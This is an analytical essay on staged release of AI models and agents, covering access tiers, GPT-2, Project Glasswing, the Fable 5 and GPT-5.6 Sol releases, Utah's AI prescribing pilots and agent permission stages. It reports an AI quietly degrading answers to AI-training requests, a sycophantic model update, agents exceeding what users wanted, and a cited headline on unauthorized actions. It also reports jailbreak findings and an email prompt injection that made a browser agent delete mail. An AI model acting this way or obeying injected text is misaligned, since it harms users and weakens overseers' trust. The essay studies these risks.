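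The remaining option is to treat each version as a separate treatment. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends platform trials for clinical AI. In these trials, new treatments can join and weak ones can leave while the trial is running. Separate results for each version require separate patients, however. To detect the fall in complications from 10 to 8 per cent, a hospital group with 100 suitable patients a week would need 64 weeks to compare one version with ordinary care, and the supplier might well have replaced the model by then.

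Rosenthal and colleagues expect continual learning to help most with loosely structured work such as writing notes, and warn that the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robots or fully autonomous systems. An agent that drafts a referral for a doctor to check is much like their note-writing example. If the hospital lets the same agent send referrals unchecked, the agent comes closer to the autonomous systems they warn about, and the hospital has a stronger reason to freeze each version until it has been tested.

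## What do AI labs learn by widening access in steps?

AI labs replace their models too often for a 64-week trial, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for one trial to cover. Instead, they usually release a new model to a limited group of users and then widen access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as releasing models to selected partners first.

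A lab may widen access in steps to learn something, to give other people time to prepare, or because officials have asked it to. Announcements tend to mix these aims, but they need different evidence. A lab that wanted to learn should be able to name a finding, while if it wanted to give others time, the relevant evidence is how they used it.

### The usual access stages

| Stage | Who gets access | What the lab can learn | Can the lab take the model back? |
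|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Security firms, government institutes | How the safeguards fail under deliberate attack | Yes, and nobody yet depends on it |
| Selected partners | Chosen companies and public bodies | Whether the model helps with real work, and what gets in the way | Yes, with some disruption |
| Paying users | Anyone who subscribes | Unexpected uses, complaints, some misuse | Yes, but customers lose a tool they rely on |
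| Everyone | Free users as well | Effects on a much more varied public | Yes, at a still higher cost |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only what other people choose to report | No |

Outside testers try to break a model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, and are the closest thing a lab has to an opposing force. Anthropic, for example, let the American and British government AI testing institutes attack several versions of its misuse filters before deploying them. Labs often skip or combine stages, and a model can go from outside testers to the general public in a single day.

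Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, requires stronger evidence than any earlier decision to widen access. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep them permanently, run the model privately, and train it further to remove its safeguards. The lab can no longer see how people use these copies, and if it later finds a fault, it can't correct copies whose owners don't want the correction.

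### Canary releases

Engineers have a quicker way to widen access, called a canary release. They send perhaps 1 per cent of requests to the new version of a program and the rest to the old one. If the new version does worse, they return everyone to the old one within minutes. They usually choose at random which users get the new version, so the old version provides a proper baseline, which experimental units have rarely had.

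The method is very good at finding common faults that a computer can count, such as crashes, error messages and slow replies. If a service handles a million requests a day, a 1 per cent canary receives 10,000 of them, and a fault that crashes one request in a hundred will appear about 100 times on the first day. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step and sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers.

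A canary release is much worse at finding faults that make the results look good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. The fault caused no crashes, and trials on a small share of users had gone well because those users liked the new version. A few expert testers had thought the model's manner seemed off, but OpenAI relied on the trial numbers and had to withdraw the update within days.

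Other faults appear only at full scale or after some time. A database that copes with 1 per cent of the traffic may fail under the full load, and an error in the monthly payroll will not show up until the payroll runs. The 1 per cent of users chosen for early access may also include no attackers.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, without exposing anyone to its replies. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. When OpenAI checked the method against the previous model's actual record, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

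Replaying real user requests is a form of shadow mode that takes few resources. But the replay ends after one reply, so labs can't see what the user would have done next. An agent that books tickets or changes files may not go wrong until several steps later.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text in passable English. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It released versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November.

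The first interval was most useful for work on detection. OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes of the model. A simple program could tell these samples from human writing with 88 per cent accuracy for the smallest model but 74 per cent for the largest. Researchers at Harvard and IBM built a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words, which raised readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54 to 72 per cent.

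The best evidence between May and August was about persuasion. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University showed people news stories written by GPT-2, and in one group 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for a real *New York Times* article. OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions of GPT-2 privately with research groups.

By November the Cornell researchers had compared the model's different sizes. Readers rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest's 6.72, so by this measure releasing the largest would add little danger. The difference between the next largest and the 355-million-parameter version, which scored 6.07, was bigger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

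OpenAI's own detector now recognised text from the largest model about 95 per cent of the time, but a detector that accurate can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags when machine-written text is rare. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both human and machine text, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495.

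OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse in those nine months. That is weak reassurance, because people who run fake accounts hide it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. In August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the largest model, which made it harder to justify holding the original back. Still, each step in 2019 produced published measurements that outsiders could check, which has not always been true of later releases.

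### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. All of them were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

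*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model not on general sale.

Anthropic published the progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), after 45 days. It says the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had found 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

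Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is more informative because people checked some of the results. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. A company that relied on the model's ratings would therefore have its engineers work on many minor problems first.

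The main lesson was that people could not check and repair flaws as quickly as the new tool found them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and 75 had been repaired. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The Army had met the same problem in Hawaii, where approval to fire did not keep pace with faster messages. Of all the limited releases of 2026, this one comes closest to an experimental unit, because chosen organisations used a new tool on real work and found out which of their procedures had to change.

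In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence in Anthropic's update counts against that claim, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

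His complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Some of the secrecy is justified, because flaws are usually kept private for up to 90 days while someone repairs them. But Garrity (2026), who follows the project for the security firm VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of flaws from 22 May until shortly before the project was five months old. By then the 90 days had passed for anything reported in May.

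The project also gave defenders some time. Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, so even a two-month delay allows several rounds of repairs where someone is available to do them. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published by Anthropic on 2 June 2026, reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

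### The June order

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on the review of powerful AI models. The Internet Governance Project (2026) quotes its main provisions. Federal agencies were to develop a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

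The order therefore makes officials the first outsiders to see a model, ahead of the selected partners. Officials have classified knowledge about attackers that no company has, so they may well notice dangers that a lab would miss. But the test and its threshold are both classified, so the public learns very little from them.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong misuse filters, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic described Fable's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, the model it had considered too dangerous to release in April.

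The change was in the filters, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for an attack. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the filters in the month before launch, and government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. The filters almost certainly existed on 2 June, so Anthropic presumably meant that it had not yet judged them good enough. It had not published a standard for this, and outsiders could not tell what made the difference that week.

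Anthropic expected to make mistakes and deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests. It told Fortune (2026) that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without being passed to the older model and that it would improve the filters after launch.

Anthropic quickly learned from the public that users objected to a hidden restriction in Fable 5. The model had been giving worse answers, without notice, to people who wanted help with training advanced AI models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, researchers objected that they could no longer trust the results of their own tests, and by the next evening Anthropic had agreed to tell users when it switched them to a weaker model. Thousands of hours of attacks on the filters had not led to this change, since the testers were looking for ways past the restrictions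 and had little reason to ask whether customers would resent them.

On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a widely used product.

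The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those presented by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

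The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence. Mythos 5 returned only in part, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad, some of which presumably protect power stations and hospitals.

Anthropic had since trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. It had also promised the government that it would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious use, and help to write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week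 government standoff*.

If weaker models could do the same things, the new filter made the world at most slightly safer, and programmers got more refusals. The change did more to satisfy officials than to stop attackers. But the episode did show that Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers it controlled. This would have been impossible with downloadable weights.

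It also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale in May, they could have discussed the technique's score in June instead of shutting down a model.

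### GPT-5.6 Sol and its twenty customers

OpenAI released its own new model more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in late June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The government's request to slow the release came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

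OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners on 26 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that the government had approved each of them individually. OpenAI did not name them at the time.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI gave the preview its own purpose, which was to find out whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty customers can help answer the second question, because they will notice quickly if a filter keeps interrupting them. They are poorly placed to answer the first, because a company that has just passed a government check is unlikely to attack anyone.

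General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI published a safety report at each stage, so comparing them may show what the preview added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) opens with five main points, and the July version opens with six. The new point is that Sol's cyber filters block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users whose harmless requests get blocked can retry with a weaker model. This may reflect complaints from the preview, but OpenAI does not say so. None of the six points describes what the 20 customers found, and the forecasts of rule-breaking replies are the same in both reports.

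OpenAI learned far more from people who were trying to break its safeguards. Four private firms attacked them for over a month, starting on 3 June. The UK's AI Security Institute also attacked them in several rounds, with more inside information than a real attacker would have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, and it often needed only hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one it heard about, but the institute expects to find more.

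The government had withdrawn Fable 5 over a single narrow jailbreak, and nobody had reported a universal one for that model at the time. Four weeks later OpenAI released Sol worldwide, although British testers expected further universal jailbreaks. There may be a good reason for the difference, since OpenAI had found that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, and Fable 5 may be more dangerous once its filters fail. But no published criterion accounts for it, and a lab preparing its next model for review could not tell from these two cases what it had to show.

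The preview therefore mainly served to satisfy officials. It added little to public knowledge, and 13 days with 20 customers gave cyber defenders almost no time. OpenAI called it a short-term step and objected to making such approvals the normal procedure, since they keep new tools from defenders.

### The pause on general release

Anthropic later took a step of this kind without a government order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using new models in its own research.

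Labs can learn from a pause like this if people keep attacking the filters while it lasts. This one is too recent for anyone to say what it has achieved. In early June, Anthropic went within a week from having no adequate safeguards to releasing a model behind them, which suggests watching how "improved" is defined. It could mean that the filters miss fewer than a certain share of test attacks while blocking no more than a certain share of harmless requests. If both figures were fixed in advance, the pause would end only when the filters met a clear standard. Without the limit on blocking harmless requests, a lab could pass by blocking nearly everything.

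### Can society learn from gradual release?

OpenAI has long argued that people and institutions need time with each generation of AI before the next arrives. Altman wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition lets the public, lawmakers and companies see what the technology does and adapt to it. A school cannot sensibly rewrite its homework rules for a chatbot that none of its teachers has used. Open-source maintainers needed no persuading in May 2026 that AI could find flaws faster than people could repair them, because they were already receiving the reports.

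The argument works best for models that the public can use. If only twenty anonymous customers have access, the rest of society learns nothing from their experience unless someone publishes it. Gradual release in Altman's sense means giving many people a series of slightly better models, whereas the limited releases of 2026 gave a few people one much better model. Those releases may be justified as a way to protect others, but they give everyone else much less practice.

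A lab chooses its few early partners because it trusts them, so months without misuse by banks and software companies are poor evidence of what criminals would do. Outside testers partly make up for this, and partners can help too if they attack the model instead of merely using it. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the weakness in Fable 5. But testers who succeed write a report instead of going on to break into something, so the lab still has to guess how much patience and money a criminal would bring to a real attack.

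Competitors also limit how much time a lab can give defenders by widening access in steps. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. On 26 June, 80 days after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits, while using about a third as much output. One test can't show that the two models are equally capable, and OpenAI put its model behind filters too. But the result suggests that defenders should count on weeks or months rather than years, as the two Brown graduates had already shown with GPT-2.

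Labs could strengthen the case for these stages by publishing more. They have to keep unrepaired flaws and working jailbreaks secret, but they could publish how many partners took part, how often the filters interrupted legitimate work, how many attacks got through, and what they changed as a result. Anthropic's May update included some of this information, and the July report on GPT-5.6 included more of it about the outside testers than about the customers. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who may see what the public does not.

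Some stages of limited access now have no planned end. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its arrangements for security professionals with three tiers of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, in which people who prove their identity and line of work can use abilities it withholds from others. This is a reasonable way to treat knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders, just as pharmacists may handle drugs that their customers may not. But verifying users does not limit what the software does afterwards, and a verified security team can still give an agent a password it doesn't need.

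## What is learned by giving an agent more freedom in steps?

Labs and companies need to set levels for how much an agent may do without asking, as well as for how many people can use it. Giving a thousand people an agent that must ask before each action carries a different risk from giving ten people an agent that acts alone.

Suppose a company's refund agent gets one case in 200 wrong, and each employee gives it ten cases a day. If a thousand employees use it and have to approve every refund, it proposes about 50 wrong refunds a day, and employees who spot nine errors in ten let five through. If only ten employees use it but it pays refunds without approval, it pays one wrong refund every other day. With all thousand employees, it would pay about 50 a day. It makes sense to try out a new freedom on a few people first, because the company loses less money. But even in a small trial, nobody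 checks a refund before the agent pays it, so an agent that misreads a rule can lose the company money all night before anyone comes in.

The expected loss is the number of cases, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody stops, times the average loss from each of those errors. An access stage raises the number of cases, while a permission stage raises the share of errors that nobody stops and often the loss from each. A company that widens both access and permissions in the same week and then sees its losses rise can't easily tell which change to reverse.

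### From shadow mode to spot checks

| Permission stage | What the agent may do | What the organisation can record | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Work on live cases, with no effect on them | How often agent and staff disagree | How people would respond, and what the agent's actions would have led to |
| Suggestions only | Draft or recommend | Which suggestions people use, change or ignore | Whether people still think for themselves |
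| Action after approval | Act once a person agrees | Approvals, refusals and the time each took | Whether the person read the proposal |
| Action with later review | Act alone, while a person checks every case afterwards | What the actions led to | Errors that leave no trace in the record |
| Action with spot checks | Act alone, while a person checks a sample | Trends over months | Most individual errors |

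Shadow mode gives the cleanest comparison between an agent and the staff, because neither influences the other. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao et al., 2026) proposes such a stage for hospitals, called "silent deployment". The hospital would record which tools the system would have called, whether the data it needed were complete, which safety rules stopped it, and how often its plan differed from the clinicians'. According to the paper, good results in this stage do not by themselves justify live use.

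That caution applies even more to an agent than to software that gives a single answer. If a refund agent in shadow mode tries to ask a customer for a receipt, the message is never sent, so the agent has no reply on which to base its next step. The company can let the agent read live records, but it has to simulate the results of the agent's actions.

Long tasks widen this gap. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that agents repairing software often take more than 40 steps, and that one early misunderstanding can affect every later step. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, only 67 per cent of 40-step tasks would be free of errors. The agent may also take different steps when given the same request again, so a single silent run of each case won't show how much its behaviour varies.

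Once people see an AI system's suggestions, wrong ones can mislead them. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. A hospital that judged such software by how often its doctors accepted the advice would have counted many of these errors as successes.

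People who approve actions all day may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approve 93 per cent of the requests for permission they receive. They may be approving by habit, or most of the requests may have been harmless. A company could find out by slipping in a few requests that users ought to reject and counting how many they approve. Airports test luggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto their screens.

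Anthropic responded by having a second AI system approve routine actions and stop risky ones. In the company's test, this system blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A careful person would probably do better early in the day, but might not by the two-hundredth request.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward works best when someone can undo them. A company can usually recover a wrong payment to a regular customer, but not a confidential letter sent to the wrong address. A company could therefore reasonably keep one agent at several permission stages at once, letting it file documents on its own, issue small refunds subject to later review, and send anything outside the company only after asking.

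### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying out most of this sequence on patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild acne. Patients send photographs of their face and answer set questions through an app, and the system picks from treatments the state has approved in advance. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists creams such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The system may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne under automatic exclusions that the office calls "hard stops".

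ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's office describe the stages differently:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | One physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| Later review | A physician reviews decisions daily, in a stage covering 500 patients | Physicians review weekly, once they have agreed with the system in at least 95 per cent of cases and found no missed hard stop "across hundreds of cases" |
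| Spot checks | A physician checks a sample every week | Physicians check at least 10 per cent every month, and every reported harm or disagreement at once |

The office may be describing its general scheme rather than Nolla's exact terms. The difference matters because, in the trade-press account, the pilot advances after a certain number of patients, while the office requires a certain result. The office says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage. After a serious injury or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

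The approval stage should catch dangerous prescriptions and show where the system and its doctors disagree. It can't show much about whether the treatment works, because acne creams usually take two or three months to improve skin. If the first 100 patients signed up within a fortnight, the system could be prescribing alone before anyone knew whether their skin had improved. The organisers of the TGN1412 drug trial made a more dangerous version of this mistake when they dosed volunteers ten minutes apart. A hundred patients are also far too few to reveal a failure that affects one patient in a thousand.

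The 95 per cent benchmark looks easy to meet, since Nolla already claims that clinicians agree with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. The rule about hard stops is stricter, but the reviewing physicians mostly have the same information as the system. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the software may recommend the wrong prescription and both doctors may approve it. The reviewers also aren't all outsiders, because Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the physician team overseeing the pilot.

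When physicians review a prescription only after it is issued, the patient may already be using the cream. That is tolerable for a mild treatment, which is presumably why the state chose acne. When physicians then move to spot checks, most prescriptions go unreviewed. If the system makes five serious mistakes in a month and physicians check a random 10 per cent of prescriptions, there is a 59 per cent chance that they check none of the five and have to rely on patients to complain.

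Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have published results from the pilot's first two months. The company's 96 per cent figure predates the launch. When results appear, they will lack a proper baseline unless someone also follows similar patients who went to a doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the FDA should have reviewed the software first, because a state can waive only its own rules.

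### Results from the older refill pilot

Utah has been running a similar pilot for longer. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has let patients there renew existing prescriptions through an AI system. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the pilot's original stages, in which physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.

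The first published results looked good. According to a summary on the website Human Progress, the system recommended a refill in 72 per cent of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 per cent of those recommendations. It passed the other 28 per cent of cases to a physician, and reviewers judged 31 per cent of those referrals overcautious.

Counting agreement with at least one of two physicians is generous. If the physicians disagreed with the system equally often and independently of each other, each could object to 17 per cent of the refills and both would object to 3 per cent, because 0.17 × 0.17 is about 0.03. Both would agree with the system on only 69 per cent. In practice, an obviously unsuitable refill would trouble both physicians, so each one's rate of disagreement was probably between 3 and 17 per cent. Utah's 95 per cent benchmark for acne is also unclear about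 whether one physician has to agree or both, which affects how hard it is to reach.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later, less favourable figures, which the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 renewals, reviewers flagged safety concerns and both physicians disagreed with the system. If the reviewers checked all of the AI's renewals, the rate was a little over 2 per cent, roughly in line with the earlier result.

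Whether 2 per cent is bad depends on how often doctors make the same mistake. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that in ordinary practice a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue without paying much attention to recent laboratory results. The department was defending its pilot, and it conceded that national data on this are limited. If the department is right, the software has a low standard to beat. But the same habit would undermine the approval stage, which relies on doctors checking the AI's requests more carefully than they check an ordinary queue.

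Doctors can also read every request carefully and still miss a problem because nobody collected the information that would reveal it. In an article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues note that no public evidence shows the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes, and some medicines on its list are safe only with regular blood tests. Reviewing more cases won't correct this fault, because every case lacks the same information.

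Outside pressure has probably helped to improve the pilot. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since required Doctronic to fill 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, so safe refills of blood-pressure drugs no longer count towards more freedom with thyroid drugs. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which had proved deadly to heart attack survivors in the 1991 trial.

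The state has been slower to check the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians and that the state had begun an independent review. By November, ten volunteer clinicians were doing that review, according to Nonalgorithmic. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that the state knew of no serious incident after three months. But the state had no solid evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Safety should come first, but the state could give the system more freedom before it knows whether the system helps patients.

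### How users loosen the controls themselves

In most workplaces no regulator decides how much freedom an agent gets, and users change its permissions as they go. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of their sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had used it some 750 times.

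The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and start watching the work as a whole. That is plausible, but users who approve everything in advance also have fewer chances to refuse a step, so interrupting is the main control they have left. People for whom the agent worked badly had also probably given up long before their 750th session, which makes the remaining users look more trusting.

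A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that the models' ability was only part of the cause, and that people were also getting used to the agent or giving it bigger jobs.

Anthropic also studied other companies' agents and estimated that only 0.8 per cent of their actions were irreversible. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of actions, but an employee who clicks "yes" without reading counts as involved. Both figures are rough, because an AI model sorted the records and Anthropic could see only part of each customer's system.

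The study shows how much freedom people give agents, but not how much they should give. To determine that, Anthropic would have to know how often unreviewed work was wrong and compare it with reviewed work. The work compared would have to be of the same kind, because users who trust an agent more may give it easier tasks.

### The browser agent and its attackers

An agent that browses the web is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Anthropic described a test of this kind of attack when it announced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. The agent read an email claiming that company security policy required employees to clean out their mailboxes, and it deleted the user's messages without asking.

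Anthropic tried 123 such cases, covering 29 kinds of attack. With no special defences, 23.6 per cent succeeded. The company then added filters, blocked categories of risky websites, and made the agent ask before purchases and other sensitive actions. The attack success rate when the agent worked on its own fell to 11.2 per cent. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

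Anthropic released the agent to 1,000 paying subscribers at this point, and advised them to keep it away from financial and medical sites. A success rate of 11 per cent for attacks is high. If a user came across ten attacks, each with that chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 70 per cent. The company argued that it had to learn from real browsing, because its testers could not reproduce the range of sites people visit and requests they make.

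By November 2025 Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1 per cent with a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better defences. The November test was harder than the August one because an automated attacker could adapt and try each scenario 100 times. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable, though the improvement is probably real. Anthropic called 1 per cent a meaningful risk, and opened the agent to all its paying subscribers the next month.

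The pilot could reveal clumsy confirmations, broken websites and surprising requests. It was a poor test of resistance to criminals, because they had little reason to write attacks aimed at 1,000 scattered people. The reward for an attack grows with the number of users, so an agent that was safe in a small pilot can become less safe after release even if it doesn't change. In this way, an access stage can invalidate what a company thought it had learned from a permission stage.

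### A small shop

In Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with the company Andon Labs, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge.

The agent found unusual products quickly, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave staff a 25 per cent discount even though nearly all its customers were staff. An employee approving each transaction would have stopped many of these errors, but might never have noticed that the agent habitually gave in to whoever asked.

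In the next phase, which it reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The shop mostly stopped losing money. The chief executive contributed little to this, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before quoting a figure to a customer helped more.

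A checklist like this is a small piece of doctrine, and Anthropic developed it the way an experimental unit would, by running the shop, seeing what failed and trying again. This method has the same weakness here as in a military unit. Models, tools and procedures all changed between the two phases, so nobody can say exactly how much the checklist helped.

### A lab's own staff as the first users

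Anthropic's employees were the shop's customers, and a lab's employees are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. This internal deployment is the first real stage, though labs tend to speak of deployment as beginning with outside customers. An agent that edits a lab's code already has real powers on valuable systems, and its permissions there may be wider than any customer would allow.

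Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei's proposal that the law require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and allow the government to block internal use as well as public release. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports both ideas.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment. It wants to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

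The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of such waits. If Anthropic kept to 14-day waits throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland expects the full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delay in training Anthropic's next model would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. These figures are all medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

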